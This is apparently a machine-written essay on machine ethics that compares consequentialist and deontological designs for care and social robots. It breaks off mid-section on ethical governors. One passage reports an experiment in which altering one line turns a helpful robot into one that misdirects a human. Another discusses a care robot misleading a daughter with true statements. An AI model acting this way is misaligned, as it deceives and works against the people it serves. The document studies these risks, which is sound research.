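# Machine ethics and the limits of implementing consequentialist and deontological rules in robots

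## Machine ethics and the moral theories it draws on

Machine ethics studies whether and how people can build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe the aim as ensuring that machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines. Much of what is called AI ethics instead concerns what people may do with machines and who should answer for the harm. In a later book with the same title, Anderson and Anderson distinguish machine ethics from an ethics for people who use machines, which makes those people responsible for avoiding bad uses. Machine ethics tries to give the machine principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets, so that it can make its own ethical decisions.

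*Machine Ethics* (Génova, Moreno and González, 2023) traces the young field from science fiction to a 1987 article in which Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics. It dates the first workshop paper, which was mainly utilitarian, to 2004 and a full meeting on the subject to 2005. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons researchers do this work. Some fear that increasingly independent machines will harm people if they are not programmed to recognize harm. Others expect to learn about ethics, because programmers soon find where a moral theory is vague when they have to write it in code.

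An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to choose between actions on moral grounds. Some philosophers object to the term because they reserve moral agency for beings with consciousness and free choice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid it for that reason. As defined here, the term does not imply that the machine is conscious or morally responsible.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

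Most writers still use the classification proposed by the philosopher James Moor. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) sorts machines by how ethics enters their behaviour. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation does good or harm, whether or not anyone meant it to. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time, and so do the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent is designed with moral considerations in mind, usually safety. Examples are cash machines that must pay out the right sum and cockpit alarms that warn of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes moral information across a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and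 intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) doubts that the watch and the cash machine should be called agents at all, because their moral qualities come entirely from their users and designers. The objection seems right, but it barely affects Moor's position, because he regards the explicit agent as the proper target of research. He defends that target by analogy with chess. A chess program is not aware of what it is doing, yet it plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. Moor suggests that a program could handle ethics in the same way.

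Unlike ethics, chess has an agreed winner. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that engineers can check a thermostat against the temperature of a room, but nobody has a comparable standard for moral conduct. Moor proposes asking the robot for its justifications and comparing them with those of good human decision-makers. This is sensible but limited, because it shifts the disagreement from the robot to the people who judge it.

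### Social robots and the medication case

A social robot is a robot whose task is to interact with people, for example as a companion, carer, tutor or guide, whatever its shape or location. A robot vacuum cleaner shares a home with people but is not a social robot, because its task is to clean the floor. Misselhorn observes that even this machine faces a small moral question when a ladybird lies in its path. To do its job, a care robot must remind people, wait for them, listen to them and sometimes hear things they would like to keep private.

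Moral questions therefore arise for such a robot in everyday use. Anderson and Anderson warn in *Robot Be Good* that machines designed to assist the elderly may face dilemmas in seemingly everyday situations. Misselhorn asks how often and how obtrusively a care system should remind somebody to take a medicine, and how long it should wait before informing the relatives if the person has not moved for a while. Autonomy, privacy, health and the family's worries conflict in these cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues are less worried about daily life, arguing that runaway trolleys are rare and that in many domains people largely agree on what decent behaviour is. Runaway trolleys are surely rare, but Misselhorn's examples suggest that reasonable people can disagree about mundane situations too.

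In a simple hypothetical case for testing each design, a care robot looks after a woman who takes blood pressure tablets. She refuses a tablet and asks the robot not to tell her daughter, who has told it to report every missed dose. The robot can remind the woman again, notify a nurse or do nothing, but the daughter's instruction still applies whichever it chooses.

### The three theories from a designer's side

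Consequentialism is the family of theories on which an act is right according to how good its results are. Utilitarianism, which counts well-being, is the best known member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the classic version an exact form. Write G(a) for the total good that an act a brings to everyone, and B(a) for the total bad. Then a is right if and only if

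G(a) − B(a) > G(b) − B(b)

for every other act b open to the agent on that occasion. A designer can turn this into a recipe: list the available actions, predict the results of each, score the results on one scale and take the highest score. For the medication case the robot would need figures for the woman's health, her trust in the robot and her daughter's peace of mind under each of the three actions.

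The encyclopedia lists eleven distinct claims within classic utilitarianism, most of them logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. Whoever programs the formula into a robot has to decide whether only pleasure counts or freedom and knowledge count too, whether to use the sum or the average, and whether to rely on likely results when the actual ones can't be known. If only pleasure and pain enter the score, the woman's privacy matters only to the extent that losing it upsets someone, and a report she never discovers may not count as a harm to her. If the designer gives privacy a value of its own, the robot will count its loss even when nobody is upset.

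Deontological theories hold that duties or rules require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would bring better results. In the most familiar forms of deontology, certain choices cannot be justified by any result, however good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). Deontologists usually also permit some acts that do not produce the most good. Many hold that a duty can belong to one particular person, as a parent's duty to her own child does. To implement deontology, a designer would write down the duties, test each candidate action against them and reject any that fail. In the medication case, the woman's request, the daughter's order and a duty to protect health would all be candidates for the list of duties, but they conflict.

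Ranking the duties would resolve conflicts between them, but someone has to justify the ranking. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a strict rule needs an amendment for every exception and so becomes very long. A program that only compares actions with rules also ignores intention, which matters in Kant's theory. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' example, John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and tells her the truth. A follower of Kant would still call his act wrong because he intended to deceive her.

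Virtue ethics starts from good character and practical wisdom, or *phronesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as an excellent, deeply rooted character trait. The right act is roughly what a person with these qualities would do. This standard gives a designer less to work with. A good nurse would be kind and discreet with the woman who refuses her tablet, but those virtues do not determine which of the three actions to take. The machine might copy a virtuous person, but somebody would have to choose that person, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a few observed acts do not reveal the reasons behind them.

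Génova and colleagues think designers have passed over virtue ethics because deontology looks a little like a program and utilitarianism like a cost-benefit calculation, while virtue ethics fits neither form. They also take this poor fit as a sign that virtue ethics describes human morality best. Their explanation of the neglect is convincing, but their conclusion about human morality needs more argument, since how easy a theory is to code is weak evidence about whether it is true.

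### What makes an act right, and how to decide

An old complaint against utilitarianism is that it requires people to calculate every consequence of every act, for everyone and for all time, which nobody can do. The usual reply distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to decide. The classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all offered overall well-being as the criterion but denied that people should consider it in every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism draws an analogy with golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but a golfer need not calculate forces while planning a shot. It draws another with investment, where total return is the measure of a good stock but the best method may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

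In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate. He also sees a difficulty for act-consequentialists, who judge each act by its own results, because they would be recommending rules that play no part in their account of what makes an act right. Other critics object that a criterion loses its force if people ignore it when they decide. Defenders answer that the criterion still helps people choose among procedures and improve them.

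A person can accept a moral criterion but act on habit and intuition, whereas a robot has only the decision procedure that its designers gave it or trained into it. The designers can use the criterion itself as the procedure, so that the robot calculates the expected value of each option and chooses the best. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* identifies this as the simplest form of act-consequentialism. Alternatively, the designers can do the consequentialist reasoning beforehand and give the robot rules that tend to produce good results.

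A robot that follows rules chosen for their consequences may look the same from the outside as one whose designers believe in duties, as Tolmeijer and colleagues remark of rule-utilitarian systems. The impossibility of calculating every consequence is therefore a strong objection to robots that calculate, but a much weaker one to consequentialism as a theory. The drawback of writing rules in advance is that their author must foresee the situations in which the robot will use them.

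### Programming a theory in, or learning from cases

Designers also have to decide how to put morality into the machine. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach supplied the usual terms in 2005. In a top-down design, programmers translate an existing moral theory or code into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from examples, or from rewards and penalties. Mixed designs combine the two. In the medication case, a top-down designer might write a rule about keeping confidences and decide whether it outranks the rule about reporting. A bottom-up designer would collect several thousand refusals, along with experienced nurses' verdicts on them, and train a system on these. A mixed design could fix a few prohibitions by hand and let the system learn the rest.

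Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a trade-off between top-down and learning systems. Top-down systems behave predictably, but human moral knowledge is rarely stated precisely enough to code, and the translation can lose or distort it. Learning systems need consistently labelled data, and they may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in training. Génova and colleagues add that designers of learning systems still need moral theory, because trainers rely on some theory when they judge which behaviour to reward.

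They also see a close relationship between top-down design and deontology, and between bottom-up design and utilitarianism. Existing systems give this little support. Seven of the nine purely consequentialist systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues classify are top-down, so the choice of moral theory is separate from the choice of how to implement it.

### What designers had built by 2020

The classification comes from a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which gives a fairly good picture of the approaches designers used in the field's first decades. They searched eight databases, followed up the results by hand and kept 49 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. One paper contains two programs, so the classification has 50 entries.

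| Theory in the system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontology alone | 15 |
| Consequentialism alone | 9 |
| Particularism alone (no general principle fits every case) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| Hybrid of several approaches | 12 |
| Configurable (the installer chooses the theory) | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

Seven of the twelve hybrid systems rank deontology and consequentialism, nearly always with deontology first. Together with the fifteen purely deontological systems, that makes 22 of 50 that used some deontology. Counting two more hybrids that include duties without ranking them would bring the total to 24. By the same broad count, consequentialism appears in 20 systems, so deontology's lead is smaller than the top of the table suggests. Virtue ethics appears once, in a hybrid.

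These labels are judgements made by two philosophers and a computer scientist. When the team wrote to 45 system authors, 12 of the 18 who replied proposed changes, mostly minor. A more serious problem is that the systems had little testing. Over half of the papers reported no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios, and the field had no shared benchmark. Only about a quarter of the systems used a robot, real or simulated, so most of this work provides little direct evidence about machines that operate alongside people.

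The survey is also out of date. Its newest entries are from 2018, when only about one system in ten relied purely on learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) has since reviewed work on machines that learn from reward, searching largely the same sources as the earlier survey.

### Two complaints

One criticism of these designs is that the moral theories are hard to specify and compute. Consequentialist designs need numerical values for goods such as trust and health, while deontological designs need rules that can handle exceptions. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) concludes that most of the problems the theories pose are intractable even for an idealised computer. Better engineering might reduce some of these difficulties.

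The other complaint is that the machine decides for the person, and this would be true even if it were perfectly engineered. Moor grants that a robot may be competent to choose a woman's next meal and still be the wrong one to choose it, since she would probably prefer to decide for herself. Similarly, a robot that weighed everything correctly in the case of the woman with the tablets would still have decided for her who learns of her refusal. Cappuccio and colleagues respond with Virtuous Robotics, their proposal that social robots should help users make better moral choices instead of making the choices for them.

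## Robots that choose by predicted consequences

A robot that applies the consequentialist criterion directly has to deal with uncertain results, so designers usually have it maximize expected utility. Write P(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) for the value of that outcome. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every outcome that a might have. Take an action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth −50. It scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the robot would prefer an action that is certain to yield 5.

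The formula needs both predictions and values, and roboticists have made more progress with the predictions, at least in simple settings.

### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is a simulation inside a robot that predicts the results of each possible action before the robot acts. The best-known example comes from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes its design and the tests of it on small wheeled robots.

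A tracking system supplies their engine with the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby. The engine then loops through the robot's possible actions, simulating each one along with what the others would do in the meantime. For each action, an evaluator gives the robot and each of the others a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A set of rules then compares the scores for all the actions and passes the results to the robot's ordinary controller. The controller can drive the robot without the engine, which runs alongside it and steps in when necessary.

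Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a person who is walking toward a hole while a robot approaches from another side.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

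The robot chooses an action by comparing the scores. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, because a slow collision is less dangerous than a fall.

This is a simplified version of expected utility, in which the engine makes a single prediction for each action and assigns no probabilities. The rule also never adds the robot's danger to the human's, so any gain in human safety, however small, justifies any damage to the robot. As a result, the sizes of the human scores hardly matter. The robot would choose the collision whether a designer scored it at 1 or at 9, whereas that difference could change the decision in an expected-utility calculation.

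Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical.

### Guarding others from a hole

The team marked out a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot, A, had the consequence engine and a goal on the far side of the hole. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H drove forward and swerved around obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. A could therefore save H only by getting in its way so that H would swerve.

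Robot A ran its engine every half second and looked ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half second allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to test about 30 possible actions. Each action was a move to a point on a six-by-five grid around the hole and the goal. With so many actions, the team replaced hand-written scores with a formula that favoured points near A's goal. When another robot was in danger, the formula favoured points near that robot even more strongly.

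In the experiment, a laptop ran the simulations, an external motion-tracking system supplied the positions, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulation beforehand. A robot in somebody's kitchen would have to work out most of this itself.

| Trial | Robots at risk besides A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A avoided the hole in every run |
| 2 | One (H) | A saved H in every run |
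| 3 | Two (H and H2) | In 33 runs, A saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 |

For the third result, the published paper reports that A saved at least one robot in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The counts come from Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) and match these percentages. A therefore saved neither robot in about 42% of the runs in which two were at risk, although Winfield says it clearly had time to rescue one.

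### Why the robot saved neither

Winfield found the explanation in the videos. A would start toward one robot, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, and turn. He calls this dithering, and says A saved neither robot because of the lost time.

The engine made a new choice every half second and kept no record of earlier ones. H and H2 began at equal distances from the hole, and the scoring favoured neither, so a slight change in position could reverse the ranking and make A turn from one towards the other. Most of A's successes were due to luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger earlier and A had dealt with it before the other became urgent.

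Recalculating from scratch was sensible when only one robot was at risk. The engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line at a constant speed. This was never quite true, but frequent recalculation corrected the error as A came closer, which made A reliable. When two robots were at risk, the same recalculation made A indecisive.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should determine it. That is a good reason not to program A to prefer one kind of victim, but a weaker reason to let it change course repeatedly. Saving one is better than saving none on almost any moral view, and A could have picked a robot to save at random and kept going.

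The failure therefore counts against the decision procedure more than against consequentialism. The engine scored each action as if A would complete it, but A might abandon it half a second later. An engine that compared whole plans could have ranked sticking with either robot above switching, although searching plans takes far more computation than searching single moves.

### Proving that the engine follows its priorities

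Thirty-three runs can show how a robot tends to behave but cannot rule out a rare mistake. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine to allow model checking, a technique that examines every possible execution of a program. Their version uses a priority order for those affected and a severity number for each kind of outcome. It keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for whoever comes first, then filters those actions by the severity for whoever comes next.

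They tested it on a simulated grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle and two humans, each of whom had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole at every step. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a human never fell in when the robot believed that this person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. In a more abstract test, they proved that the engine chose an action predicted to let a human fall only if every alternative was also predicted to let a human fall.

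These proofs are stronger than the experimental evidence, but they show only that the engine follows the priorities its designers gave it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language requires someone to have already set the priorities, and that it treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where privacy and reporting often conflict, as they do when the woman refuses her tablet.

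### Humanoid robots and one changed line

The next version ran on NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, placed the engine in an "Ethical Layer" that checks the controller's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the wheeled robot evaluated every point on its grid, while the NAO evaluated only two fixed locations and up to three points along the other robot's predicted path.

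The layer calculates safety from distance. If an agent would end up d metres from a dangerous spot, its safety is

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

The curve gives a predicted safety of about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it and 0.92 at half a metre. When the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or lower, the action's score is equal to that value. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot is obeying an order. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the curve's two constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

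Four experiments tested the robot, with a second NAO standing in for the human. When the robot's initial goal was dangerous and nobody had given it an order, it went to the safe location. When the "human" ordered it to the dangerous location, it went. When the "human" walked toward danger, the robot intercepted it. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go elsewhere while the "human" was approaching danger, and it intercepted the "human" before carrying out the order.

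*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) slightly understates this engine's role by describing it as specifying what the robot should not do. The engine also sent the robot to places outside its controller's plan.

The layer enforced its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which kept noise from making the robot switch between actions. This threshold might have reduced the earlier robot's wavering, but none of the four experiments put two people at risk. If two rescues scored within 0.2 of each other, the layer would enforce neither under the rule as written.

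A year later the same researchers showed how little separates a helpful robot from a harmful one. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, modelled their experiment on the shell game, in which a player has to guess which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. The robot knew which button brought a reward, while the NAO that played the human did not. About once a second the robot compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either one. It predicted where each agent would end up, and gave the human's outcome a desirability q_h and its own a desirability q_e. A single line of code then determined the overall score:

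- Helpful robot: q = q_h
- Competitive robot: q = q_e
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_h

All three robots used the same predictions. The helpful robot pointed to the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise stayed out of the way. The competitive robot walked to the correct button itself and sometimes blocked the human's path. The aggressive robot directed the human away from the correct button and did nothing when the human was already heading for the wrong one.

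Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", and it follows directly from the formula. They conclude that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about settings that users or engineers can alter, and most of all about hackers. They accept that hackers can also attack robots that have no explicit ethics, but argue that a small set of explicit rules is an easier target.

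Their experiment supports only part of this. It shows that changing one line of code was enough to reverse this robot's behaviour, but it does not compare how easily an attacker could reach that line with how easily they could misuse an ordinary robot. The danger also seems to come mainly from the robot's ability to predict and influence people, which a sales robot would need even if nobody had tried to make it ethical.

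### From simulated falls to users' profiles

The researchers presented these experiments, now about a decade old, as proofs of principle. Winfield and others later used the engine for other purposes. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) describes a robot that uses one to keep a safe distance from others while travelling along a corridor. In *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), one robot simulates an action and speaks it aloud as a story, and a second robot runs the story in its own simulator.

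Recent work on robots that serve several people has moved from predicting physical harm to representing what users care about. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is already helping one person in a public place when someone else asks for help. Each user supplies a profile through an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how much priority various groups should get. The robot negotiates with itself on behalf of both users. It puts forward one user's circumstances, one at a time, and evaluates them by the other user's ranks. It accepts a claim when the circumstances revealed so far score higher than everything the other user could put forward.

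In their example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to a pharmacy. Alice ranks people with small children at 4, people in urgent need at 3 and elderly people at 2. Bob ranks them at 5, 3 and 4. The robot considers Bob's claim first because he interrupted. By Alice's ranks, his age scores 2, while her child and urgent need total 7, so the robot rejects his claim. It then argues for Alice by citing her child, which by Bob's ranks scores 5 against 4 for his age, so Alice keeps the robot. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies can override the whole procedure.

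Reichert and colleagues tested this with ten fictional users. They worked out by hand what should happen for all 45 pairs, with each member of the pair as the interrupter in turn, and the software's decisions matched in all 90 cases. Decisions took roughly 1 to 1.6 seconds, of which about one second was start-up time. Because the expected answers came from the same profiles and rule that the software used, the test shows that the program works as intended, but not whether real people would find its decisions fair. They ran all the tests in simulation.

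The paper describes the scoring as inspired by utilitarianism, but the robot only adds up ranks attached to people's circumstances. It does not predict what will happen to Alice's child or to Bob if either has to wait. Adding ranks is quick and easy to explain, but it treats an order of priority as a set of amounts. Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions, yet somebody with a small child and an urgent need scores 7 and goes ahead of them, which she may not have intended.

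The framework also depends on letting users adjust the robot's ethics, which Vanderelst and Winfield warned against. Fixed settings are harder to tamper with, but they leave every user with the manufacturer's values. For a care robot, this seems at least as serious a problem as tampering, because the robot's ordinary decisions concern the user's own life.

### The medication case in numbers

The care robot's problem shows how much the values in such a calculation matter. Suppose that a missed blood pressure tablet carries a 5% chance of a harm that the designer values at −100. Suppose also that notifying a nurse averts 80% of this harm, but costs w because it overrides the woman's wishes. These figures are purely illustrative, and the real risk from one missed tablet may be much smaller. The expected utilities are

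EU(do nothing) = 0.05 × (−100) = −5

EU(notify) = 0.01 × (−100) − w = −1 − w.

The robot notifies the nurse if w is less than 4 and keeps quiet if w is more than 4. At exactly 4 the options tie. If one manufacturer set w at 3 and another set it at 5, the first robot would notify the nurse about the woman and the second would not, even if both had identical sensors, medical knowledge and predictions.

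In general, the robot's choice switches when w = p × r × H, where p is the probability of harm, r is the share of it that notifying averts, and H is the size of the harm. If the true risk is 2%, for example, the threshold falls from 4 to 1.6. Medical research could in principle provide p and r, but no study of blood pressure can provide H or w. H and w affect the choice only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

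On these figures, each notification has a 4% chance of preventing a harm, so 25 notifications prevent one harm on average. The designer has to decide whether preventing one such harm is worth overriding a patient's wishes 25 times. A nurse or a patient could have a sensible opinion about that, but few people could say whether w should be 3 or 5.

The robot's choice can also change with the list of actions it considers. Suppose a second reminder persuades the woman 30% of the time and annoys her enough to subtract 0.5 from the score. It scores −3.5 − 0.5 = −4, which is better than doing nothing, and better than notifying the nurse whenever w is above 3. If the designer set w at 3.5 and forgot to include a second reminder, the robot would notify the nurse even though reminding the woman again would score higher.

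### Specifying what is good

The designer must decide what counts as good before the robot can make this calculation. The 2014 engine scored only danger. In the medication case, it would notify the nurse whatever the value of w, because its scores don't include lost autonomy and the woman is safer if the nurse knows. The NAO version might behave differently. If its designer regarded a missed tablet as leaving the woman safe enough to pass the 0.75 threshold, the decision would depend on orders, and she and her daughter have given opposite ones. The two engines came from the same laboratory but could reach different decisions about her, and neither would take her privacy into account.

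The robot's choice also depends on whose good it counts. If it counts the daughter's relief at being told as worth 2, the threshold for w rises from 4 to 6, and the robot will override the woman's refusal in some cases where it would otherwise have respected it. An impartial consequentialist would normally count that relief, but many people would feel that it should carry little weight in a decision about someone else's body and secret. The self-negotiation framework could give the mother and daughter separate profiles, but someone would first have to decide that the daughter is a party to the dispute.

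Choosing how far ahead the robot should predict is just as hard. Ten seconds was long enough for a robot to predict a fall into a hole, but high blood pressure does its damage over years. A report today might prevent an injury, or it might teach the woman to hide her tablets so that nobody learns of later refusals. A longer period takes in such effects but makes the predictions less reliable. A designer who shortens the period, or discounts later effects heavily, makes a moral decision about how much the woman's future trust matters.

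Finally, the designer has to compare different kinds of goods. Expected utility does this with numerical weights. Winfield and colleagues instead ranked human safety above everything else, which in effect gives it infinite weight, and Reichert and colleagues added up ranks. Each method fixes how much of one good to give up for another, even if nobody writes this down. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may unknowingly build in their own beliefs when they choose which considerations users can rank, and they recommend involving ethicists and user groups.

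Recent evidence suggests that telling a robot in ordinary language which value to put first is not a reliable way to avoid the problem. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models that interpret both images and text and that roboticists use for planning. The test contained 8,707 household scenes in which possible actions served different values. Without instructions about which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default choice, the models picked a correct action only 13% to 25% of the time. Random choice would have been correct about 20% of the time, and six of the ten models did worse than that.

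Han and colleagues generated the scenes and value labels with AI models and tested fairly small planners, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems or real homes. Further training raised one model's accuracy on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. The default preferences are still worrying, because a planner of this kind might lean toward reporting the woman with the tablets even though no designer had chosen a value for w, and it might still do so after she had told it to put her privacy first.

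### Is consequentialism still the best basis?

Della Foresta (2020) argues in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for an ethical machine. He is mainly interested in future machines with general intelligence, but his reasons also apply to simpler robots. He says that consequentialism is algorithmic by nature, and that a machine can do the calculations more reliably and impartially than a person can. Consequentialism also judges everything by a single standard, so there are never two principles that demand incompatible actions. If a machine follows several duties, they may conflict and leave it without an instruction, which is particularly dangerous when no human is there to help.

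Della Foresta's example involves two self-driving cars that can communicate. A third car, driven by a person, is about to hit the first, which has five occupants. Braking, accelerating or carrying on would endanger all five and an unknown number of people in other vehicles. If the second car, with one occupant, drives off the road, the first can swerve into the empty space. He concludes that the cars must sacrifice the one to save the five, and that consequentialism always provides an unambiguous answer that a machine can compute.

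Della Foresta's example is clear largely because he stipulates the difficult parts. The cars know who will be harmed under each option, and they only have to count people. He admits that a realistic version would need probabilities and more variables. Once those variables include goods as different as health and privacy, the conflict between principles returns as a disagreement about how to weight them. A robot with w set at 3.9 will reach a verdict about the woman's tablet, but that is no evidence that 3.9 was the right number.

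A single standard does not guarantee that the machine will act well when options tie. Winfield's robot had a single aim, to keep the others out of the hole, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. A rule for breaking ties would have helped, but a designer could also give a duty-based robot a rule for resolving conflicts between duties. Consistency and a guaranteed answer are advantages in a machine, but they come from having a complete procedure, whether or not it is consequentialist.

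Della Foresta is more persuasive when he answers the objection that a consequentialist machine would have to know everything. He replies that the machine only needs to do as well as people, who manage without omniscience, and that it could use rules of thumb such as concentrating on local benefits and discounting distant ones. This defence is fair and fits the distinction between what makes an act right and how an agent should decide. But a robot that attends mainly to those nearby no longer counts everyone equally, so it gives up some of the impartiality he values.

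These objections still allow a more modest claim. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read his team's paper. She thought that any plausible moral theory must pay some attention to consequences, so one could claim that the robot responds to one kind of moral consideration without claiming that it chooses the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that consequences have a practical advantage because a robot can estimate them, and that he finds it much harder to see how to build a robot based on duties or virtues.

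That is a good reason to include a consequence engine in a care robot, but not to let it make every decision. Some designers will think the robot should keep the woman's confidence unless her life is in danger, no matter how the smaller risks add up. They could try to express this by making w very large, but w would then in effect be a rule.

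## Robots that follow rules and duties

A designer can directly write a rule that a care robot must keep a woman's secret unless her life is in danger. Rules seem natural for machines because ordinary programs consist largely of instructions of the form "if X, do Y". Stenseke notes that deontological rules have the same form, and that many researchers expect them to need less computation than predicting consequences. In the ideal case, the robot would have the right action stored for every situation and would only have to look it up.

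Stenseke argues that this ideal depends on the robot recognizing X correctly and on Y being an appropriate response in every instance of X. He thinks both conditions are immensely hard to meet outside very simple machines. A toaster could perhaps manage with a short list of actions that are always good, but a robot that moves among people would need to be nearly omniscient.

Stenseke argues that general rules work in human law because lawyers and judges interpret them, and that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose so that courts can decide what they mean as new situations arise. A robot caring for a patient cannot consult a court, so its designers have to settle doubtful cases beforehand or leave the robot to settle them.

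### "Do not deceive" and "do not harm"

To follow the rule "do not deceive", a care robot would have to estimate what people will infer from its answers. The simplest version of the rule only forbids statements that the robot's own records show to be false, so it allows true statements that mislead. Suppose a woman has not taken her tablet, and her daughter asks the robot whether her mother has had a good day. The robot replies that she ate all her lunch and phoned a friend. Both statements are true, but the daughter will probably conclude that her mother also took her tablet.

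A robot might also deceive people by its manner. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object that calling machines "moral" invites users to believe that a robot may care for them, and they consider the resulting relationship deceptive. If they are right, a sympathetic voice could mislead the woman even if everything the robot told her was true.

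A robot that recognized deception perfectly might still do the wrong thing by avoiding it. A man with dementia might ask every evening when his wife is coming home, although she died years ago. Some carers would tell him the truth, some would change the subject, and others would say that she is running late. A designer who programs "do not deceive" without exceptions takes one side of this disagreement for every such patient.

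Harm is harder to recognize than deception. Stenseke observes that for a self-driving car at high speed, "do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions, whereas a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in a potentially unlimited number of ways. A care robot might knock someone over, embarrass her in front of a visitor, or do so much for her that she stops doing things for herself.

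Stenseke adds that the best way for a machine to obey this rule might be to do nothing. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows. If the robot stays silent about the missed tablet, it does not actively cause harm but may fail to prevent some. The designer has to decide whether the rule also covers failing to prevent harm.

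Adding detail to such rules helps only in situations their author can foresee. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles on making AI systems act according to human values. They point out that this gets harder as systems become more autonomous, because the systems can then encounter a wider range of situations.

### A governor for patients and carers

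One common design uses rules as a filter that blocks forbidden actions. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built an "ethical governor" of this kind for military robots. It checked each proposed lethal action against constraints drawn from international humanitarian law. If the action passed, the governor's only output was permission to fire.

Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can leave patients with a blank face, so that carers misread their feelings and the relationship suffers. The robot's task is to step in when either person's dignity is threatened. A filter that only blocks the robot's own actions can't respond to what the patient or carer does, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules that trigger a response.

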